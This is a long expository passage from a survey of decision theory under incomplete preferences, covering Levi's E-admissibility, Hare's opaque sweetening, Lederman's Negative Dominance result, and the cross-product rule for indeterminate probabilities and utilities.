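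This works whenever teaching fails the earlier test. A lottery that gives her law with probability q and music otherwise is worth q on the first function and 1 − q on the second. It beats teaching on both if q is more than x and 1 − q is more than y, and such a q exists exactly when x + y is less than 1. Walley proved more generally that maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the menu includes every mixture of the options on it and the set of probabilities is convex and closed. Walley also thinks it reasonable to assume that the mixtures are available. If they are, the dispute with Levi would be mostly about formulation.

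This is guaranteed only if the set is closed. Schervish and colleagues construct a convex set of probabilities that includes only part of its boundary. Adding a single boundary point makes another option E-admissible, but the same options are maximal with or without that point, even if the agent can randomise freely.

Levi answers that menus rarely include every mixture of their options. If they always did, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options, and economists could not infer preferences from such choices. That doesn't seem so bad for economists, since they could study choices from two options and their mixtures instead. But Levi is right that randomising isn't always possible. The graduate can toss a coin, but she may not be able to bind herself to the result. If the coin selects music and the law firm's offer is still open, she faces her original choice again. The two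 leaders might be able to carry out the result of a coin toss but be unable to defend deciding a war that way.

When randomising is impossible, the two rules still disagree, and it is unclear whether a coin toss she can't make should count against teaching. Under an axiom that Seidenfeld and colleagues adopt, it does, because any option that is inadmissible when all the mixtures are available is also inadmissible when they are not. Bradley finds this odd as a requirement of rationality, since the agent is choosing only from the options she has. Levi's case against teaching doesn't need the axiom, because she can choose either law or music, and every permissible function ranks at least one of them above teaching.

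### Choosing between law and music

In the first version, law and music are the graduate's only E-admissible options. Levi holds that she may choose either as far as expected utility is concerned.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, challenges Sen's similar claim that an option's being maximal is enough to justify choosing it. Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, can save one of her two children only by condemning the other. Neither option is better, so both are maximal, and Sen's claim implies that she would be rationally justified in choosing either. Jitendranath finds this implausible because it means that her choice is not hard, in the sense of having no rationally justified option. Jitendranath does not assess Levi's rule, but it would face the same objection if one of Sophie's permissible utility functions favours saving one child and another favours saving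 the other. Levi can reply that a choice may be hard in another sense, because the agent has to make it without resolving the conflict in her values. If Sophie would not be irrational to save either child, it doesn't follow that her reasons favour that child or that she will have nothing to regret.

An agent who wants more guidance can apply a secondary criterion to the E-admissible options. Levi's main example is security, under which she chooses an option with the highest minimum expected utility. Levi does not require this criterion, and treats it as expressing a further value the agent may have. Using it does not reflect pessimism about which function is correct, because she has already used everything her permissible functions imply about expected utility.

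Security is used only to choose among E-admissible options. Teaching has the highest minimum of the three jobs, but it isn't E-admissible when law and music are both available, so she may not choose it. If only law and teaching are on offer, both are E-admissible, and she must choose teaching because it has the higher minimum. She must therefore reject law when teaching is the only alternative, but may choose it when music is available too. This violates alpha, which Bradley considers a serious drawback of Levi's two-step procedure. Levi accepts the violation because her choices were never meant to reveal a single ranking of the options.

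Gärdenfors and Sahlin avoid the problem by using maximin from the start, which gives a complete ranking. But maximin violates the independence axiom. Law and music both have a minimum utility of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Independence then implies that a coin toss between them is as good as either, but maximin ranks the toss higher because its minimum expected utility is 0.5.

Both uses of the minimum have a further problem when the set consists of utility functions. To find a job's minimum, we have to compare its utilities on the two functions, but each function's zero and unit are arbitrary. The next table gives each job's minimum in the first version after we add 1 to, or subtract 1 from, every utility on the second function.

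| | Original scales | Second function plus 1 | Second function minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Music | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Maximin selects teaching, law or music, depending on the scale, although the functions represent the same preferences in each column. If she applies security only to law and music, the result is a tie, law or music, again depending on the scale. Maximality and E-admissibility are unaffected because they compare options only within each function. Levi's examples in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* avoid the problem by using one utility function throughout and varying only the probabilities.

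Jansen and colleagues deal with it by rescaling every function so that the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This makes the minima well defined, but they can then depend on outcomes that aren't among the agent's options. Suppose we add unemployment to the list of outcomes, with a utility of −4 on the first function, which emphasises financial security, and 0 on the second. After rescaling, music has a utility of 0.8 and teaching 0.88 on the first function, while the second function is unchanged. The minima are now 0 for law, 0.8 for music and 0.4 for teaching, so maximin selects music instead of teaching, although the agent is still choosing between the same three jobs.

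The graduate therefore needs some reason to treat the worst outcomes on her two functions as equally bad, and the best as equally good, before she can rely on these minima. She could also define security without comparing utilities. Levi notes that "security" can refer to an option's worst possible outcome, and that people may care about different kinds of security. If she cares about the lowest salary each job might pay, she can break the tie between law and music by comparing those salaries, which are already on a common scale.

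## Lotteries over outcomes that are hard to compare

Maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all forbid the graduate from choosing an option if another has higher expected utility on every permissible function. It is hard to see how she could defend an option that is worse on every evaluation she allows. But her functions can rank two lotteries the same way while ranking the outcomes differently, and philosophers have found two kinds of case in which this shared ranking of the lotteries looks suspicious.

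### A bonus in one of two boxes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) starts with someone who has no preference between two items and still has none when either becomes slightly better. The graduate has this attitude to law and music. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes gets the law contract and which gets the music contract. Someone then adds the small signing bonus to one of the boxes. The graduate knows all this and may take one box, but she can't look inside.

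| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Law⁺ | Music⁺ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Plain box | Music | Law | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As before, the bonus adds 0.01 to the utility of either job on both functions. On the first function, the sweetened box has an average utility of 0.5 × 1.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.51, and the plain box has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second function swaps the utilities of law and music, which leaves both averages unchanged. All three rules therefore require her to take the sweetened box. More generally, if the bonus adds r to the utility of law and s to that of music, the sweetened box's average utility is higher by (r + s)/2, which is positive on every function that gives the bonus any value.

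If the coin landed heads, the sweetened box contains law⁺ and the plain one contains music, and she has no preference between these. If it landed tails, they contain music⁺ and law, and again she has no preference. So she already knows that she does not prefer the contents of the sweetened box to those of the plain one. If she could look inside, she could reasonably take either box, so it is odd that being unable to look should oblige her to take the sweetened one.

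### Prospects or informed preferences

Hare develops a theory for each side and leans towards the one he calls prospectism. On this theory, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one utility function that completes the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility applied to the set of all such functions. She must take the sweetened box, because it has the higher expected utility on every one of them.

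The rival theory, deferentialism, lets her use different functions for different states of the world. To combine utilities from different functions, we first put them on a common scale by giving the same two outcomes utilities 0 and 1 on every function. If we give law 0 and law⁺ 1, the bonus adds one unit. Music then has utility −100 on the first function and 100 on the second, and music⁺ has −99 and 101. An option is permissible if some assignment of functions to states makes its expected utility at least as high as every alternative's. Here is one such assignment.

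| | Heads, second function | Tails, first function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Law⁺: 1 | Music⁺: −99 | −49 |
| Plain box | Music: 100 | Law: 0 | 50 |

She may therefore take the plain box. The opposite assignment favours the sweetened box, so she may instead take that one. The idea is that her better-informed self would allow either choice, and she may defer to that self without knowing how the coin landed.

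Bales, Cohen and Handfield discuss two of Hare's arguments for the sweetened box in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. The first is that the bonus gives the agent a reason to take that box, while nothing she knows favours the plain one. The second compares her choice with a case where there is only one box, which contains law or music depending on a coin toss, and she can take it with or without the bonus. In that case she should obviously take the bonus. Her chances of each outcome are the same when there are two boxes, so if only outcomes and their probabilities matter, she should take the sweetened box as well.

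Bales and colleagues reject both arguments because they accept Competitiveness, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every possible state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Choosing the plain box meets this condition. Refusing the bonus when there is a single box does not, because she would get something worse whichever contract the box contains.

They also argue that we can't count up reasons in the way the first argument requires. Suppose a fire has destroyed your possessions, and a charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right box also gets a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and both boxes also get a suit. If it lands tails, the casual voucher goes in the right box and neither gets a suit. You strongly prefer a suit plus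 the casual voucher to anything that includes the suit shop's voucher. Each box gives you the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box contains the dollar. Yet you should take the left box, because only it might contain the combination you want. This is a good objection to counting the dollar as a separate reason, but it doesn't affect prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes and also recommends the left box if your preference for that combination is strong enough.

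Their other example replaces the coin with a die. If law goes into the sweetened box only on a six, the plain box has a five-sixths chance of containing law and the sweetened box a five-sixths chance of containing music⁺. Prospectism now permits choosing either box. Bales and colleagues find this surprising, since with a single box the bonus decides the choice whatever the odds. But choosing between a box that probably contains law and one that probably contains music is similar to choosing between law and music directly, where either is permitted even if one comes with the bonus. With the graduate's numbers, the bonus is decisive only if the chance that law is in the sweetened box is between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. A larger bonus would widen this range.

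### Caring about expected value

In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) raises an objection to every theory that requires an agent to choose an option whenever all the permissible utility functions give it the highest expected value. Suppose a donor can fund either free meals or an arts programme, and the two donations are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. If the donor drives east, they can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every function therefore gives driving east the higher expected value, although the donor is certain that the result will not be better than if they drove west. Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to value, so a theory that requires the donor to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

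*Hard Choices Made Harder*, by Doody, describes a reply from the philosopher Ralf Bader that doesn't mention expected value. Both boxes give the graduate a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as law, and a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as music. But the sweetened box also gives her a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as law⁺, and the plain box gives her none. The sweetened box is therefore never less likely than the plain one to reach a given standard, and is sometimes more likely to. Decision theorists call this relation stochastic dominance.

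The definition needs care when preferences are incomplete. Lederman compares two lotteries that we can describe with fruit. One gives slightly more than a two-thirds chance of two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing. The other gives equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or two of each. For someone with no rate of exchange between the fruits, the first lottery is at least as likely to reach every standard, yet it alone might leave her with nothing. Lederman therefore uses a stricter definition. We must be able to pair each portion of the dominant lottery's probability with an equal portion of the other's, so that the dominant lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The sweetened box passes, because we can match law⁺ with law and music⁺ with music. (Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also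 take up the connection with opaque sweetening, the usual name for Hare's puzzle.)

This matching compares law⁺ on heads with law on tails, and Schoenfield could object that only comparisons between outcomes in the same state are relevant. Doody shows that the dispute comes down to four principles that can't all be true.

- Neutrality: if two options give the same chances of the same outcomes, be indifferent between them.
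- Strict dominance: if you prefer one option's outcome in every state, prefer that option.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: when you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
- Never worse: if you don't prefer the other option's outcome in any state, you are not required to prefer the other option.

A third box, which contains law on heads and music on tails without the bonus, shows the conflict. Neutrality makes the third box equal to the plain box, and strict dominance makes the sweetened box better than the third. Sensitivity to sweetening then makes the sweetened box better than the plain one, but under "never worse" she need not accept this. Doody adds that neither side should find this proof very troubling, since each already rejects a principle that the other accepts.

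### Arguments that compare outcomes only within a state

Doody gives another argument for taking the sweetened box, one that doesn't assume neutrality. Suppose you don't prefer a ski trip to a beach trip or the reverse, even when $20 is added to one of them. A coin has been tossed, but you can't see how it landed. If you press the ski button, you win the ski trip on heads; otherwise you win it on tails. If you press the beach button, you win the beach trip on tails; otherwise you win it on heads.

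| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | Ski trip | Beach trip |
| Press only the ski button | Both trips | Nothing |
| Press neither | Beach trip | Ski trip |

Compared with pressing neither button, pressing only the ski button gains you a ski trip on heads and loses you one on tails. If neither trip affects how much you value the other, you should be indifferent. Pressing the beach button as well loses you a beach trip on heads and gains you one on tails, so you should again be indifferent. If indifference is transitive, you should be indifferent between pressing both buttons and pressing neither, so if you are offered $20 for pressing both, you should prefer to press both. These two options have the same structure as Hare's boxes, but no step in the argument compared a ski trip with a beach trip.

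Doody does not think this settles the question, because the same kind of reasoning leads to a strange result. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for the sweetened box, which contains one of the trips and $20, or roll a die for free. If you roll a one, you get the plain box, and on any other number you get the sweetened box. Rolling never gets you anything worse than paying would, and five times out of six it saves you $2.50. But prospectism requires you to pay, because the chances of each trip are the same either way and your expected money is $17.50 if you pay and about $16.67 if you roll. Doody used this kind of case against prospectism in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019).

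This can be explained, although it looks bad for prospectism. Rolling carries a one-in-six chance of missing out on $20. Avoiding that risk is worth about $3.33 to someone who is neutral about risk, so $2.50 is a reasonable price. The loss is hard to see because it might come with a switch from one holiday to the other. But since you don't know which holiday you would be giving up, the switch can't make rolling attractive.

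The principles on the other side also have problems. Bales and colleagues present Competitiveness as the simpler core of a stronger principle. The stronger principle requires an agent to choose an option if it is no worse than the alternative in any state and better in some. Suppose a spinner can land on red, green or blue, and the graduate must choose between two of these options at a time.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
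|---|---|---|---|
| X | Law⁺ | Music | Law |
| Y | Law | Law⁺ | Music |
| Z | Music | Law | Law⁺ |

X is better than Y on red and incomparable with it otherwise, so the stronger principle requires X over Y. It likewise requires Y over Z because of green, and Z over X because of blue. These requirements form a cycle among options that, with a fair spinner, offer the same chances of the same jobs. Hedden argues that a similar principle about people, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and "not worse" for anyone else, also produces cycles and is therefore false. Hedden concludes that arguments about choice under parity and uncertainty fail if they rely on this principle. Competitiveness only determines what she may do, so it doesn't generate the cycle by itself, but the stronger principle can no longer be used to support it.

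Competitiveness also has odd results when each lottery involves only one good. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* considers someone who is neutral about risk and values each of two goods, say apples and oranges, at a constant rate, but has no settled exchange rate between them. In one coin toss, she loses four apples on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two oranges on heads and wins four on tails. The apple toss is worth nothing to her on average and the orange toss is worth one orange, so she should prefer the orange toss. But on heads she doesn't prefer losing two oranges to losing four apples, and on tails she may not prefer winning four oranges to winning four apples. Competitiveness then permits her to choose the apple toss.

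Deferentialism does worse, because it permits her to refuse a toss that wins a hundred apples on heads and loses one apple on tails. She can justify this by valuing an apple at 0.001 on heads and at 0.999 on tails, on a scale where an apple and an orange together are worth 1. The hundred apples are then worth 0.1, and the toss has an expected utility of about −0.45. Nothing in this gamble is hard to compare, so she has no good reason to use different functions for the two results. Cases like this are a strong reason to take the sweetened box, even though she won't prefer its contents.

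### Preferring a lottery without preferring any of its prizes

Another puzzle, unlike Hare's, does not depend on which outcome occurs in which state. In the first version of the graduate's choice, a fair coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, and teaching has 0.4. She therefore prefers the toss to teaching. But the toss will give her either law or music, and she prefers neither to teaching, because one function ranks law below teaching and the other ranks music below it.

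This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent who cares about lotteries only for their prizes should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. If her preferences are complete, this means only that a lottery isn't better than another when its best prize is no better than the other's worst, which nobody disputes. If her preferences are incomplete, the principle is appealing because she will end up with a prize, not a lottery. If she wouldn't prefer any of the toss's possible prizes to teaching, it is hard to say why she should prefer the toss.

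Negative Dominance is weaker than Competitiveness. It doesn't apply to Hare's boxes, because the sweetened box might contain law⁺ and the plain box might contain law, and she prefers law⁺ to law. So someone who takes the sweetened box can still accept it. Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the new case, because teaching is certain to give her something at least as good as teaching, and the toss has no chance of doing so.

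The clash also arises at utilities other than 0.4. In the second version, teaching is worth 0.6 on both functions, so she prefers it to the toss, though she doesn't prefer it to either law or music. More generally, suppose teaching falls between the other two jobs on both functions. If its two utilities add up to less than 1, some coin toss between law and music, perhaps a biased one, beats it on both. If they add up to more than 1, teaching beats some such toss on both. Her two functions satisfy Negative Dominance for these three jobs only if the sum is exactly 1, and in that case she has no strict preference between any two lotteries over them.

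### The impossibility result

Someone attracted to Negative Dominance could answer that the graduate's functions describe her poorly. Lederman's result is harder to answer, because it doesn't assume that a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. It concerns the consumer who doesn't prefer to trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. We can write these trades as (4, −2) and (−2, 4), and keeping what she has as (0, 0), where the first number is the change in apples. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two trades she must make.

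On average, this toss gives her an extra apple and an extra orange, which she would certainly like. But someone who accepts Negative Dominance can deny that the average matters, because it doesn't reflect that she gains one fruit only by losing some of the other. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average and is a much easier choice. Lederman therefore assumes only that she values a lottery at its average when its prizes differ in just one kind of fruit. This is close to true by definition for someone who values each fruit at a constant rate and is neutral about risk. The other main premise is independence.

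Consider a lottery decided by a fair four-sided die, in the three forms below.

| Die | Balanced | Improved | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
| Two | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Three | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Four | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |

1. She is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four apples. The same is true of four oranges.
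2. The balanced lottery is an even mixture of these two gambles, so by independence she is indifferent between it and keeping what she has.
3. The improved lottery adds four oranges to the loss of four apples, and four apples to the loss of four oranges. She therefore prefers it to keeping what she has.
4. In the improved lottery, two and three both win her four oranges and differ only in apples. Their average is (−2, 4). One and four both win her four apples, and their average is (4, −2).
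5. By independence, we can replace each pair with its average, so she is indifferent between the improved and the averaged lotteries.
6. The averaged lottery is the coin toss between the two trades. She therefore prefers the toss to keeping what she has, although she prefers neither trade.

The last step violates Negative Dominance. Lederman also shows that much weaker premises lead to the same conflict. The consumer can have firm views about many trades, as long as she finds two suitable trades, in opposite directions, incomparable with keeping what she has. She can also be averse to risk, or value each extra apple less than the one before. Roughly, the conflict still arises if her preferences over amounts of a single fruit meet two conditions. Every gamble must be as good for her as some definite amount between its best and worst results, and for any three amounts, some gamble between the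 best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

### What to give up

One response is to deny that she values single-fruit gambles in this way. Lederman shows that a set of utility functions can respect Negative Dominance if it contains every function that never falls when she gets more fruit. One such function assigns 1 to any result that leaves her with at least as much of each fruit as she has now, and 0 to everything else. On this function, both trades and the toss between them are worse than keeping what she has. Another assigns 0 to any result that leaves her with no more of either fruit than she has now, and 1 to everything else. On that function, the trades and the toss are all better than keeping what she has. With both functions in her set, she has no preference between the toss and keeping what she has. But she would also have no preference about whether to take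 a toss that wins a hundred apples or loses one. A set this large avoids the conflict only by removing preferences that she clearly has.

Rejecting independence is more promising, and Lederman has developed a theory that does so. On this theory, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes if the agent can compare every two of them. The consumer therefore accepts the easy toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), but need not accept the hard one between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). The theory also requires her to prefer stochastically dominant lotteries. Lederman proves that these two requirements are consistent with Negative Dominance. Independence still holds for lotteries whose prizes are all comparable with each other.

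The theory is incomplete, since Lederman has found no simple formula for calculating what a lottery is worth under it. It also rejects two steps of the proof, although rejecting one would be enough to block it. Under the theory, the agent is not indifferent between the balanced lottery and keeping what she has, even though she is indifferent about each of the gambles that make up that lottery. She is also not indifferent between the improved and averaged lotteries. It is an open question whether a theory of this kind could make her indifferent in the first case.

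Economists have had other reasons to doubt independence since the 1950s, when Maurice Allais described seemingly reasonable choices that violate it. But his examples depend on aversion to risk, and people who defend such choices usually say that this aversion is permissible rather than obligatory. Negative Dominance would require the consumer to violate independence even if she is neutral about risk, and Lederman would like an explanation of why she should but doesn't have one.

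The remaining choice is between Negative Dominance and incomplete preferences. Lederman objects that if we give up Negative Dominance, the graduate would have to value the toss for something other than its prizes. But on each of her functions, the toss's value depends only on its prizes. On the first function, the chance of law makes up for the risk of music, and on the second, the chance of music makes up for the risk of law. No single prize does this on both functions. It isn't clear why she should need one unless we treat her preferences as basic and her functions as a mere summary of them, whereas Levi treats the functions as basic.

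Lederman suggests that people who think "better" is vague can give a similar explanation. It may be definite that the toss is better than teaching, and definite that either law or music is better than teaching, but indefinite which of the two is. This won't help anyone who thinks that the values themselves are incomplete.

Lederman also argues that if she could reasonably take any of the three jobs, it would be bizarre for her to insist on a toss between law and music when the only alternative is teaching. This is a real difficulty for maximality, which in the first version permits all three jobs but requires the toss over teaching. E-admissibility avoids the difficulty there because it already forbids teaching when both other jobs are available. Lederman rejects this reply because teaching is permissible against law alone and against music alone. But permitting teaching in each pair and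 forbidding it among all three is the failure of gamma again, and anyone who accepts that failure can answer the argument.

But in the second version, Levi's rule produces a similar pattern. If the graduate permits the averages of her functions, she may choose any of the three jobs, but she must choose teaching over the toss. Suppose teaching is worth 0.99 on both functions, almost as much as the best job on each. On each function, the toss has an even chance of giving her the worst job. She could sensibly choose law, or music, and still refuse to toss a coin between them when teaching is available. Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer teaching to the toss, because she doesn't prefer teaching to either prize. This is hard to believe, and it makes Negative Dominance the most doubtful of the principles in the conflict.

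Some philosophers instead reject incomplete preferences. Lederman thinks that the puzzle is some evidence that preferences should be complete, but not strong evidence. If the consumer knows that neither trading nor keeping what she has is better, and that nothing else is at stake, it is unclear what reason anyone could give her to form a preference. The relation between lotteries might also be untidy without casting doubt on the relation between outcomes. For example, we can disagree about what a casino bet is worth and still be sure how to compare bundles of dollar bills.

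*Share the Sugar* uses a similar conflict to argue against incomparable values in general. Instead of independence, it relies on the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good prospects. Given incomparability and some background assumptions, this principle conflicts with a weak form of Negative Dominance. Lederman, a co-author, notes that the principle is appealing because people have interests, which apples and oranges, or security and creative work, do not. Even where people are involved, the argument supports completeness only if Negative Dominance is more credible than incomparability. The graduate's reasonable preference for a nearly ideal teaching job over a coin toss suggests that Negative Dominance isn't more credible.

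## When probabilities are indeterminate as well

In the lotteries so far, the graduate knew the chances and was undecided only about how to value the results. More often she would be undecided about both. Levi allows for this by letting an agent have more than one permissible probability function, just as she may have more than one permissible utility function.

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, illustrates indeterminate probabilities with a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. In one choice, the agent can bet on red or on black. In a separate choice, she can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Each winning bet pays $100.

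| Bet on | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Red | $33 |
| Black | $0 to $67 |
| Red or yellow | $33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | $67 |

It seems reasonable to choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, but no single probability function strictly favours both bets. Red is the better bet only if the probability of black is below a third, and "black or yellow" is better only if the probability of yellow is below a third. These two probabilities add up to two thirds, so they can't both be below a third. If an agent permits every way of dividing the two thirds between black and yellow, each of these choices is best on some permissible probability function. Each also has a higher minimum expected utility than its alternative, so an agent who uses security to break ties would choose it.

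### The cross-product rule

When both probabilities and utilities are indeterminate, Levi's cross-product rule allows every permissible probability function to be paired with every permissible utility function. If B is the set of permissible probability functions and V is the set of permissible utility functions for outcomes, the permissible pairs are the members of B × V. For example, three probability functions and two utility functions make six pairs.

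Each pair of a probability function and a utility function gives every option an expected utility, and an option is E-admissible if its expected utility is highest under at least one permissible pair. Levi therefore distinguishes the set of permissible utility functions over outcomes, which the agent's values determine, from the set of permissible expected utility functions over options, which her values and probabilities determine together.

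The rule looks harmless, but it can permit an agent to choose an option that everyone she is trying to agree with would reject.

### A bet that both parents like

Suppose again that the graduate's father evaluates the jobs with her first function and her mother with the second, and that teaching is worth 0.6 on both. The graduate can take the teaching job or accept a bet that gives her the law job if the governing party wins the next election and the music job if it loses. Her father thinks the party has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and her mother thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. Neither thinks the result would make any of the jobs better or worse.

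Her father expects the bet to lead to law, which he favours, so he values the bet at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Her mother expects it to lead to music, which she favours, so she values the bet at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Both therefore prefer the bet to teaching.

| Probability of a win | Utilities | Bet | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's (0.8) | Father's | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mother's (0.2) | Mother's | 0.8 | 0.6 |
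| Average (0.5) | Average | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Father's (0.8) | Mother's | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mother's (0.2) | Father's | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The obvious compromise is to average the parents' probabilities and, separately, their utilities, but this favours teaching, because the average utility function gives law and music 0.5 each and so makes the bet worth 0.5 whoever wins the election. The cross-product rule adds the pairs in the last two rows. Someone with the father's probabilities and the mother's utilities expects the bet to lead to the job she likes least, so she values it at only 0.2.

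If only the parents' own pairs are permissible, the graduate must take the bet. Under the cross-product rule, she may take either the bet or the teaching job, and the parents' shared preference for the bet is no longer unanimous among the permissible pairs.

### Why no compromise keeps all the shared preferences

A different compromise does not solve the problem. If the father gets 90 per cent of the weight in both averages, the bet is worth about 0.69, which is still more than teaching. But this compromise would reject the bet in favour of a job worth 0.7 to each parent, although both would still prefer the bet. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and their utilities are not exact opposites, then only their own two probability–utility pairs respect all the strict preferences they share.

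An evaluation that respects all the shared preferences has to be a weighted average of the parents' expected utilities, which is different from averaging their probabilities and utilities separately. The equal-weight average gives the bet a value of 0.8, as both parents do. The next table shows how much each job contributes to expected utility on that average, depending on who wins.

| | Party wins | Party loses |
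|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Music | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Teaching | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Law contributes 0.4 to the bet's value if the party wins, and music contributes 0.4 if it loses. But on this evaluation law is better than music if the party wins and worse if it loses. No probability for the election, combined with one utility for each job, could produce this reversal. Averaging preserves the parents' agreement about the bet by making the value of a job depend on the election, which neither parent thinks is relevant to it.

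Unequal weights have the same defect, though less obviously. If the father gets 90 per cent of the weight, law ranks above music whether the party wins or loses. But teaching lies 61 per cent of the way from music up to law if the party wins, and 76 per cent of the way if it loses. The two figures match only if one parent gets all the weight.

We could average the parents' probabilities without this difficulty if they disagreed only about the election, or their utilities if they disagreed only about the jobs. The difficulty did not arise for Levi's two leaders because they share a utility function. Letting the value of a job depend on the election does not help much. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, which extends the 1989 theorem, finds that a compromise then exists only under very restrictive conditions, at least if the utilities can be identified.

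### Levi's reply

The theorem was awkward for Levi, who had defended the cross-product rule in *Hard Choices* by appealing to shared preferences. He accepts the theorem but denies that the parents' two pairs represent their common ground. If the parents suspend judgment about both the election and the jobs, they have four points of view to consider, including the two crossed pairs. Not all four share the preference for the bet.

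The parents' agreement about the bet is a poor guide because it depends on their disagreement about the election. Suppose they came to give the party the same probability of winning, q. The bet would then be worth q to the father and 1 − q to the mother. These can't both be more than 0.6, so at least one parent would prefer teaching, whatever q is. Further inquiry into the election would therefore end their agreement.

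Levi's own argument is about evidence. He holds that an agent should have a policy, which he calls a confirmational commitment, that determines which probability functions are permissible given each body of evidence she might have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar idea, but Levi lets the policy permit several functions at once and lets the agent revise it.

1. If the parents disagreed only about the election, their common ground should include every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. This is the case for convexity from shared preferences.
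2. Which probabilities are permissible depends on the evidence and the policy for interpreting it.
3. A further disagreement about the jobs changes neither of these.
4. So every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is still permissible when they disagree about the jobs too.

Levi concludes that probabilities and values should be free to vary independently. In his view, an agent's doubts about what is worth having give her no reason to change her estimate of what will happen.

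Seidenfeld and colleagues could reject the first step, since they deny that permissible probabilities must include all averages. The argument also doesn't establish the cross-product rule. Even if certain probability functions and certain utility functions are permissible, and neither set depends on the other, the graduate might be permitted to use the father's probabilities only with the father's utilities. To exclude this, Levi needs to hold that whether a probability function is permissible doesn't depend on the utility function she uses with it. That is plausible if probabilities should depend only on evidence. She would need a strange reason to think that she may use the father's forecast when she assumes that law is the better job but not when she assumes that music is.

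Ruling out the crossed pairs is less strange if the probability and the utility in each pair come from the same source. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to trust an old teacher, who has told her both that she would succeed as a musician and that a musician's life is the best there is. She may treat this as one question, and then nobody has recommended a crossed pair, which would accept the teacher's view on one point but not the other. Levi would reply that the teacher could be right about her talent and wrong about the value of the life. This seems correct, and even in this case she would do well to consider the two separately. But it is harder to say here that she must regard every combination as permissible before she has thought about it.

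### Starting from preferences among acts

According to Levi, the deeper disagreement is about which judgments come first. He derives evaluations of options from permissible probabilities and permissible utilities. As he describes them, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish start with evaluations of options, or acts, and derive probabilities and utilities from these evaluations. On their approach, if both parents prefer the bet, that preference is part of the data, and a theory that makes teaching permissible leaves some of it out. Their approach also has practical support, since the parents may have to decide before the election, and each will think that choosing teaching would be a mistake.

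Because of the theorem, Levi concedes that the set of expected utility functions for the options need not be convex. The set of probabilities and the set of utilities can still each be convex, and he continues to require that they are. Both sides accept E-admissibility, so they disagree about which pairs of probability and utility functions are permissible, not about how to choose once the pairs are given.

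Nau does start from preferences among acts, for finitely many states and outcomes. Without completeness, the basic axioms give a convex set of evaluations on which the value of an outcome may depend on the state, as the value of law does in the table above. Decision theorists normally exclude this with an axiom requiring a preference between two fixed lotteries, conditional on one event, to hold conditional on other events too. That axiom leaves a single probability–utility pair when preferences are complete, but when they are incomplete it guarantees only that the set contains at least one such pair.

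Nau therefore strengthens the axiom and can then represent the agent's preferences by a set of probability–utility pairs together with all the weighted averages of their expected utilities. The averages form a convex set, but the pairs among them usually don't. In the parents' case, the averages form a line segment, and only its two endpoints are probability–utility pairs.

The stronger axiom also affects the lower bound on an act's expected utility. In one of Nau's examples, with three states and three outcomes, the standard axioms imply that a particular act has an expected utility of at least 0.5, but every probability–utility pair that fits the agent's stated preferences gives it at least 0.564. The bounds differ because the standard axioms allow evaluations that don't come from any such pair.

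Nau's theorem allows sets formed by the cross-product rule, but also sets in which particular probabilities are paired with particular utilities. Nau remarks that pairing two separate sets freely "lacks a compelling axiomatic basis", although it arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities independently. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to derive the cross-product rule from preferences, but Levi relies instead on the claim that probabilities should be judged by evidence.

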